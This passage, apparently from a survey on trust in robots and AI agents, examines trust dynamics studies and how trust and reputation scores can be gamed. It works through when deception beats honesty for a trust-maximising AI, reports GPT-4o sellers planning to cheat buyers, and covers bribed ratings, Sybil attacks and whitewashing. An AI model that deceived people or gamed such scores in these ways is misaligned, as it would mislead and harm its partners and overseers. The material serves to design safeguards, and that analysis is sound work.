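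A robot's manner can also raise trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), a pilot study, compared a robot that offered help and adapted its conversation to the person with one that only answered when prompted. People trusted the first robot more, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between the two.

What a robot says after a failure matters too, and people may reward it for shifting the blame. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had 16 people decide whether to let simulated hospital robots deliver medicine on their own. From these decisions, the researchers estimated how trust changed after each type of message:

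| Message after a failed delivery | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of fault | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

If these estimates are right, a robot rewarded for trust on the next delivery would earn the most reward by denying fault to people who trust it and giving a long explanation to those who don't. The reward is the same whether or not the message is true. With so few participants, the smaller differences are uncertain. Each delivery involved a robot with a different name, so people could not learn that a particular robot often denied fault falsely. Mangalindan and colleagues recommend denial only when the robot was not at fault.

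### Trust as a means, and enough of it

A robot can become more trusted without any reward for trust. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a robot that collects objects while a person watches. Its reward is 3 for a success, −4 for a failure, 1 for asking the person to do the job, and 0 if the person interrupts. In difficult trials it succeeds 75% of the time, so the average reward for an uninterrupted attempt is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. People who trust the robot let it continue 94% of the time, and people who don't let it continue 43% of the time. This lowers the average reward for an attempt to about 1.18 with a trusting person and 0.54 with a distrustful one. The robot should therefore ask the distrustful person for help, since asking gives a reward of 1.

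In a test with 18 people, this robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. People also reported more trust in it afterwards (50.7 against 44.9). But the experiment is weak evidence that acting to build trust helps. The robot attempted difficult objects when it judged the probability of high trust to be above about 0.73, and a robot considering only immediate rewards would use almost the same threshold. So its advantage may come mainly from predicting when people would interrupt.

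In traffic, people who trust a robot to give way may stop giving way to it. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people in a driving simulator meet a self-driving car trying to merge into their lane, 20 times for each of three controllers. One controller was predictable and accommodating to build trust, another was hard to predict to gain influence, and the third switched between the two approaches.

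| Controller | Median trust (1 to 7) | Median comfort (1 to 7) | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | Increasingly refused to let it in |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 | Mostly gave way |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Gave way about as often as with influence only |

The trust-only car resembles an agent that always cooperates, since people liked it and took advantage of it. Mun and colleagues conclude from a simulation that people took advantage of the car because it was predictable rather than because it was willing to yield. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive towards a predictable car. The human drivers never met a car that was both predictable and assertive, like a tit-for-tat player.

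*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes "trust satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. A robot on a rescue mission might repair trust after a mistake, lower it when a task exceeds its abilities, or hand more control to a person so that the team needs less trust. This removes the incentive to raise trust without limit, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. Webb and Hunt leave moral judgements to the human members of the team.

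### Making trust the final goal

A far more ambitious proposal would give a highly advanced AI the goal of maximising the total trust that adults place in it over time. The obvious danger is that the AI would win trust by lying. Supporters reply that trust takes a long time to grow and one exposed lie can destroy it, so honesty may earn more trust in the long run. People often deceive others because they need trust only for a while, as a fraudster does until the money arrives or a politician does until the election. An AI that seeks trust for its own sake would need it indefinitely.

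Supporters see another advantage: nobody would have to write down everything people value, because an honest AI would have to learn this to keep people's trust. The AI would also have a reason to strengthen education and law enforcement and to fight disinformation, because doing so would make its rivals' lies easier to expose.

Evidence is mixed on whether trust is slower to gain than to lose. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking* estimates that in easy tasks, a failure destroys high trust 71% of the time and a success never restores low trust. In difficult tasks, it estimates that a failure destroys high trust only 33% of the time and a success restores low trust 64% of the time, though the 64% figure is very uncertain. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that trust rose quickly after success and fell sharply after failure. These studies concern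 mistakes, and people may react more strongly to lies.

#### Where honesty overtakes deception

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose trust in an honest AI starts at zero and each year closes a tenth of the gap to a ceiling of 0.8. A deceptive AI has full trust of 1 from the start, but each year there is a probability *d* that people discover the deception, after which trust is zero for ever. With a discount factor of γ per year, the expected totals are

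$$\text{honesty} = 0.8\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-0.9\gamma}\right], \qquad \text{deception} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

| Discount factor γ | Honesty | Deception, 10% chance of discovery a year | Deception, 1% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.99 | 72.7 | 9.2 | 50.3 |

Honesty is the better strategy if the discount factor is above about 0.926 when the chance of discovery is 10%, or above about 0.980 when the chance is 1%. If we interpret the discount factor as the probability that the relationship lasts another year, these thresholds correspond to average durations of about 14 and 51 years.

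Forgiveness also helps the deceiver. If trust falls to 0.4 instead of zero after discovery, the threshold at a 10% chance of discovery rises from 0.926 to 0.962.

The chance of discovery may also shrink as the AI improves. If that chance starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the deceiver has an 81% chance of never being found out. Expected trust in it then never falls below 0.81, while trust in the honest AI never exceeds 0.8, so deception earns more reward at every discount factor.

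An AI could also be honest at first and deceptive later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an AI that has honestly earned a trust level of 0.8 benefits from starting to lie once the yearly chance of discovery falls below about 0.25%. Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that a sufficiently capable AI might make this switch.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar effect of valuing future returns in the trust game. Two self-interested players took turns as investor and trustee, with no reward for trust itself. They learned to trust each other when they valued future returns highly and revised their estimates slowly.

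An AI with a high discount factor might give future generations so much weight that it imprisons everyone alive today to prevent a catastrophic war, expecting later generations to be grateful. Supporters therefore want some discounting, but they do not propose a discount factor that would avoid both this outcome and deception.

#### Objections and replies

One critic suggested that the AI could raise trust to a high level and then kill everyone at once, so that the rating could never fall. Supporters answered that the goal is to maximize the sum of trust over time, and dead people add nothing to that sum, so keeping people alive would serve the goal better. The critic was more concerned that an AI still learning might settle on such a strategy even if it was not the best one available. Supporters agreed that this could happen.

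Another critic doubted that lies reduce trust much, since many people support political leaders they know to be liars. Supporters of the original argument replied that believing what a leader says is different from believing that the leader is on your side. Followers may forgive lies that seem to benefit them, they argued, but would feel betrayed if the leader acted against their interests. This reply weakens their argument, because an AI could then lie freely to any group that believed it was on their side.

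Another objection was that people disagree about what makes an AI trustworthy. An AI trying to please everyone might divide humanity into those who adore it and those who fear it. People also want things that not everyone can have, such as high status. Supporters replied that people can accept losing if they consider the rules fair, and that an advanced AI might reconcile groups that now seem irreconcilable.

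Supporters also considered competition between a dishonest AI and an honest one. The dishonest AI might gain trust and resources faster, so the honest one would have a reason to prevent rivals from being built. Supporters acknowledged that this could leave the honest AI ruling the world, perhaps with most people's approval.

The most basic objection was that the AI would exploit whatever measure of trust its designers chose. For example, it could bribe or threaten people into giving favorable survey answers. Supporters suggested combining surveys with evidence of people's behavior, and counting only the trust of clear-headed adults who are free from pressure. One critic preferred to reward accurate predictions, which are easier to check, but supporters objected that a light switch is reliable too, and reliability is not what they mean by trust. Supporters also considered requiring the AI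 to always be honest, which would need a workable definition of honesty. They conceded that they had left out the hardest part, defining and measuring trust, and had no solution to it.

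## How trust scores are gamed and what limits it

Trust is good only when it is warranted, but a designer can reward only what a program can measure, such as how often a partner relies on an agent or how highly the partner rates it. An agent games its trust score if it raises the score without becoming more trustworthy.

### When a score can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem for any reward that stands in for another. They call a true reward and its proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

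$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi'),$$

where J is the expected return. Switching from π′ to π then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. In one of their examples, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but a robot gets 1 for each room. It earns more for the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) than for the kitchen alone (worth 3).

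A reward of 1 for each kept promise has the same flaw. Suppose an agent makes its partner eight promises worth 1 each and one worth 50, and breaking a promise harms the partner as much as keeping it would have helped. If the agent keeps the small promises and breaks the large one, it earns 8 and leaves its partner 42 worse off. If it breaks two small promises and keeps the rest, it earns only 7, although its partner gains 54.

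Better weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result holds because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Suppose a large promise is worth 50 small ones, but the designer values it at 45. An agent that breaks one large promise to keep 47 more small ones then gains 2 in reward and leaves its partner worse off.

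The theorem covers a single agent in a fixed environment and doesn't address how likely the agent is to find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and cite experiments with hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all amount to the same behaviour. A designer can therefore restrict what the agent can do, or how hard it optimises, instead of looking for a perfect score.

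*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that fits trust scores better. Under its definition, a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the earlier definition. For a trust score, the base policy could be the conduct of agents that get no reward for the score. Those that keep small promises probably tend to keep large ones too, so a partner can learn something from a count of kept promises. Training agents on the count can break that correlation.

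### What each measure leaves open

The designer can measure trust through a partner's actions, reports, payoffs or beliefs. Each can be raised cheaply.

| Measure | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| How often the partner relies on the agent | Take away the partner's alternatives |
| What the partner reports | Bribe or threaten the partner, or write reports under false names |
| How well the partner does | Harm it and then repair the harm, or help it at a third party's expense |
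| What a model predicts the partner believes | Hide failures from the partner, or exploit the model's errors |

In the version of the trust game where betrayal leaves the investor with $8 instead of the $10 it could have kept, a self-interested investor trusts only if it thinks the chance of good treatment is above 2/7. If the trustee can reduce what the investor keeps by not trusting from $10 to $8, any chance above zero is enough. The investor then trusts more often, even though the trustee is no more reliable and the investor can no longer keep $10 by refusing.

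Reports can be even cheaper to manipulate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry where clients rate AI agents that sell services. A single rating could move an agent's score across a threshold of 90. On the cheapest blockchain, the median cost of doing this was $0.0027, while the median agent there had received about $0.70 in payments. The payment figure is rough because it is hard to tell which payments belong to which agent.

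An agent can get full credit after a failure even when its trust score uses predicted beliefs, which seem safer because the partner doesn't have to report anything. If the partner never learns of the failure, it goes on believing in the agent, and a correct prediction reflects that belief. If the agent also trains the model that makes the prediction, it may be rewarded for the model's mistakes.

### Eight small favours and one large betrayal

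The Beta-distribution score that Guo and Yang used for drones goes back to *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). It starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure, so an agent that has done eight small favours scores 9/10 = 0.90. One large betrayal then lowers its score only to 9/11 = 0.82, or to 9/13 = 0.69 if failures count triple, which is still well above a newcomer's 0.50. If each favour reduced the agent's reward by 1 and the betrayal added 50, the agent has gained 42 overall.

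Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales.

One suggested defence is to give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If feedback is weighted by transaction value, with the favours worth 1 each and the betrayal worth 50, the score falls to 9/60 = 0.15. The lower score warns the next partner but doesn't protect the victim, who saw a score of 0.90 before the betrayal.

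To protect itself, the victim would have to weight the agent's past favours by their value relative to the current deal. If the deal is worth 50, eight favours worth 1 each count as only 0.16 of a good outcome, so the score is 1.16/2.16 = 0.54, barely better than a stranger's. But an honest agent would then need 400 such favours to reach 0.90. Weighting by value also makes fake deals more useful, because two accomplices can pass the same $1,000 back and forth and praise each other each time.

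An agent can also use a good record at one kind of task to get work of another kind. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines systems that estimate an agent's skill at a new task partly from its record on other tasks. In the formula it tested, an agent with no record on the new task inherits its score from the old one, however little weight the formula gives to evidence from other tasks. One fabricated success on the old task is enough to gain trust on the new one, and 24 do no more damage than one, so limiting how much evidence an agent can collect does not prevent this.

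The starting counts in Jøsang and Ismail's formula would change this. If evidence from another task has a weight of 0.05, one fabricated success gives a score of 0.51 and 24 of them give 0.69. A limit would then have some effect, but honest agents would also take longer to prove themselves.

### Getting paid twice for the same trust

Suppose an agent gets a reward equal to every rise in its trust score and loses nothing when the score falls. If the score goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7 again, the agent gets 0.2 twice, double what it would have got by reaching 0.7 and staying there. The trust bonus for the robot that gave advice about protective gear had this one-sided form, although it shrank so fast that later rises added little reward.

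Subtracting reward when trust falls stops an agent from profiting by repeatedly losing and regaining it. If a trust score rises by 0.2, falls by 0.2 and rises by 0.2 again, potential-based shaping without discounting gives a total reward of 0.2, the same as for a single rise. But proper shaping also sets the potential to zero when the game ends, which subtracts the agent's whole final score and removes any lasting incentive to be trusted. If the designer lets the agent keep the final 0.2, it has a reason to finish with a high score by whatever means.

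A designer can instead reward agents at every step for the level of their score. *Gossip Agents* (2026) does this with deep Q-learning agents in Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma, adding each agent's current reputation, weighted by β, to its payoff. Agents in the comparison group neither saw reputations nor were rewarded for them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of seeing reputations.

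Rewarding the level of the trust score avoids rewarding the same rise twice, but it may deter betrayal only weakly if the score ignores stakes. When the betrayal above lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.82, the agent loses about 0.08β per step. Even if the score never recovered, the total loss would be about 0.8β at a discount factor of 0.9. With β = 5, the agent loses about 4 and gains 50 from the betrayal.

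### Building a reputation to spend it

A good reputation makes an agent's future business more valuable, but it also gives the agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts a volume of business each period. An honest agent earns a small fee on that volume, while a dishonest one seizes a share of it, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor reputation or none.

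An example with invented numbers illustrates how the temptation grows. The fee is 5% of the volume, the agent can seize 60%, and re-entry costs 5. The discount factor is 0.9, the volume stays constant, honest work costs nothing extra, and a fresh start is worth only what it costs.

| Volume per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 55 |

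The same agent is honest when it does little business but dishonest when it does a lot, because the fixed cost of re-entry matters less as volume grows. Testing it at a volume of 20 would not reveal the dishonesty.

Gatta and colleagues add a deposit, proportional to the volume, that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose tying up the money costs the agent 2% of the deposit per period. At a volume of 100, a deposit above 6.25% of the volume makes honesty the better choice. If a fresh start is worth 20 instead of nothing, the deposit has to exceed 29%, which costs an honest agent more than a tenth of its fees. An agent that ignores the future would need a deposit of more than 51%. A deposit can therefore work without a reputation, but it is much cheaper when the agent also has a reputation to lose.

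#### What language-model sellers planned

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar incentives in a simulated market where the buyers and sellers were copies of GPT-4o. The researchers prompted these agents but did not train them by reinforcement learning. A seller earned 4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and 6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality, which cost the buyer 4. Buyers saw each seller's past ratings.

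Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans. All of them planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. 63% planned to shed a bad record by re-entering the market, and 43% planned to exploit the early rounds. 23% planned to build a record on cheap products and cheat on expensive ones, and 16% planned to use the delay before ratings appeared. These are averages over five runs, and a stated plan is weaker evidence than an action.

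Sellers could then attach a warrant, a guarantee backed by money in escrow. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge a product after purchase, and a seller caught falsely claiming high quality lost 8. Cheating earned 6 − 8*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a challenge, so honesty paid better if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both sellers and buyers did better.

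Warrants helped less when a price war put sellers under pressure, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 without warrants. This is hard to attribute to the pressure alone, because markets without warrants had far fewer counterfeit sales in the pressure experiments than in the ordinary ones. That may be because sellers could talk to each other only in the pressure experiments.

#### Raising the stakes slowly

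A partner can limit its losses by starting small. Biologists have modelled a strategy called raise-the-stakes, which offers a little at the first meeting and invests more each time the other party matches it. In their simulations, the strategy spread among individuals that never helped, and others could not exploit it effectively.

How well gradually rising stakes protect a partner depends on how fast they grow. Suppose an agent behaves well for nine rounds and betrays its partner in the tenth. The partner gains the stake in each of the first nine rounds and loses it in the last. If the stakes start at 1 and double each round, the partner gains 511 and then loses 512. If they rise by 1 each round, it gains 45 and loses 10. Slow growth leaves the partner ahead overall, though it doesn't prevent the betrayal.

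Starting small also means both sides forgo the benefits of larger deals in the meantime. Small tests can mislead too, as they would with Nobandegani and colleagues' trustees, who responded better to larger transfers.

### How small lapses use up a reputation

An agent can also lose its reputation without any large betrayal. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived players. The short-lived players don't know whether the long-lived player is committed to one way of behaving or pursues its own payoff, and they see only a noisy signal of what it did.

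Suppose the other players are 99% sure that a player is committed to honesty. A committed player produces a bad signal 10% of the time by accident, and an opportunist that cheats occasionally produces one 14% of the time. A single bad signal lowers the others' confidence only from 99% to 98.6%, so an occasional lapse barely damages the opportunist's reputation. But after 1,000 rounds, the opportunist will have produced about 140 bad signals, compared with about 100 for a committed player, and the others' confidence will typically have dropped to about 3%.

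Cripps and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, others eventually learn that a player is an opportunist if the honest behaviour would not be an equilibrium of a single round. Returning money in the trust game is not such an equilibrium. With perfect monitoring, however, one deviation can expose the player immediately, and fear of exposure can sustain a reputation forever.

They suggest that a reputation lasts only if others continue to have reason to doubt it, for instance because a player's character may change. Learning agents can change in this way while they train, and a score can reflect this by giving old evidence less weight, as Jøsang and Ismail propose. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a perfect record never counts for more than 10 good outcomes, so even after a very long one, a single failure lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.83. The drawback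 is that old betrayals also lose weight.

### Friendly raters and new names

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists other attacks that apply to any shared reputation. Agents can collude to praise each other, run many identities at once (a Sybil attack), discard an identity with a bad record (whitewashing), or give rivals unfairly bad ratings. McKee and colleagues used a reward that compares an agent's standing with the group's average. If a reward like this based standing on ratings instead of a count of actual work, giving rivals unfairly bad ratings would be especially tempting.

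Giving more weight to highly rated raters doesn't prevent gaming, because accomplices can first raise each other's ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) instead starts from the providers a buyer already trusts and traces payments outwards from them. One of its methods limits a provider's rating to the amount that can flow to it along these paths. Fake buyers that pay only each other add nothing to the rating, because no money reaches them from the real buyer's network.

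One study used records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, to simulate attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what these buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar histories. But the average payment was about 9 cents, so a fifth of a buyer's spending may be a small sum. The tested method also doesn't help an honest newcomer who has no link to the buyer's network.

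#### Making newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when anyone can get a new name for free. Players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma, and each period some leave and are replaced by newcomers. If players trust newcomers, anyone can cheat, change names and cheat again. Players can prevent this by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them.

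If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. Honest newcomers are treated this way only because others could change their names. The group then loses about 5% of what full cooperation would give. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may exclude poor ones. In one example, rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the fee must exceed about 111 to deter a rich player from cheating to gain 1, but a poor player expects to gain only 10 from its whole time in the game.

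Their preferred remedy is an intermediary that issues each person one identifier per community. A cryptographic technique called blind signatures lets it do this without knowing which identifier belongs to whom. For software agents, the intermediary would have to tie each identifier to an owner, since one owner can run any number of copies of an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes recording the human or corporate owner of every agent, including agents that other agents create.

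If the designer of a simulation assigns all identities, an agent cannot learn to discard its own. Its good behaviour in that simulation is therefore no evidence of how it would behave in a market where it could easily get a new identity.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by stakes | Large betrayals after small favours | Honest agents need long records, and fake large deals become more useful | Theory |
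| Charging for lost trust | Repeated falls and rises | Weak lasting incentive to earn trust | Experiments with learning agents, but not with trust scores |
| Slow-moving baselines | Lowering expectations to get easy credit | Slow to recognise real change | In use with learning agents, but the protection against gaming rests on theory |
| Costly identities | Fresh starts and fake raters | Burden on honest newcomers | Theory and simulated attacks |
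| Delayed checks | Harm that appears only later | Harder learning | Prompted language models |
| Unfamiliar partners | Mutual praise and private arrangements | Many partners needed | Experiments with learning agents on exploitation, but not on trust scores |
| Rewarding accurate trust | Trust beyond what the agent deserves | No direct incentive to be reliable | Theory |

In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, agents learned to mismatch their actions only when they could keep the reward for entering a state, which supports taking that reward back.

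A slow baseline also needs a penalty for behaviour below expectations, because without one it can make gaming more rewarding in a long game. Suppose an agent earns credit whenever it behaves better than expected, and the expectation moves a fraction η of the way towards its latest behaviour at each step. If the agent normally scores 1, scores 0 for ten steps and then returns to 1, the expectation drops almost to 0 when η is 0.5, but only to 0.90 when η is 0.01. The slow baseline gives much less credit for the first good act, but it takes so much longer to recover that the agent eventually collects 9.6 in credit instead of 2.0. In both cases, subtracting credit whenever the agent falls below expectations cancels the gain exactly, before discounting.

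Delayed checks work best when someone holds the money until the check is done, as with the warrants in Lei and colleagues' market. The delay is a problem for agents that learn by trial and error, as it was with Hughes and colleagues' inequality penalty. A designer could give a provisional reward at once and correct it after the check, but an agent that discounts future rewards heavily, or whose game ends before the check, would still gain from cheating.

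Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners prevents accomplices from inflating its score with praise. The closest experiments are Piche and colleagues' tests with trained exploiters and Perera and colleagues' tests with defecting newcomers. Both measured payoffs, which are harder to fake than ratings, but neither shows how an agent rewarded for its trust score would treat strangers. An agent may also behave well in a low-stakes test and betray a partner when more is at stake, as in the example of the growing business.

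An agent no longer gains by seeming more reliable than it is if it is rewarded for accurate trust rather than high trust. Suppose its penalty is (T − *q*)², where T is its partner's trust and *q* is the share of promises the agent keeps. An agent that keeps 60% of its promises but has a trust of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.09. It can avoid this penalty by becoming more reliable or by making its partner trust it less. However, an agent that always breaks its promises and has a trust of 0 also incurs no penalty, so it has a reason to become reliable only if it benefits from the business that trust brings.

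The designer also still has to measure *q*, and counting kept promises ignores their size. An agent that keeps 99 small promises and breaks one large one scores 0.99, so a partner whose trust is 0.99 would count as perfectly accurate.
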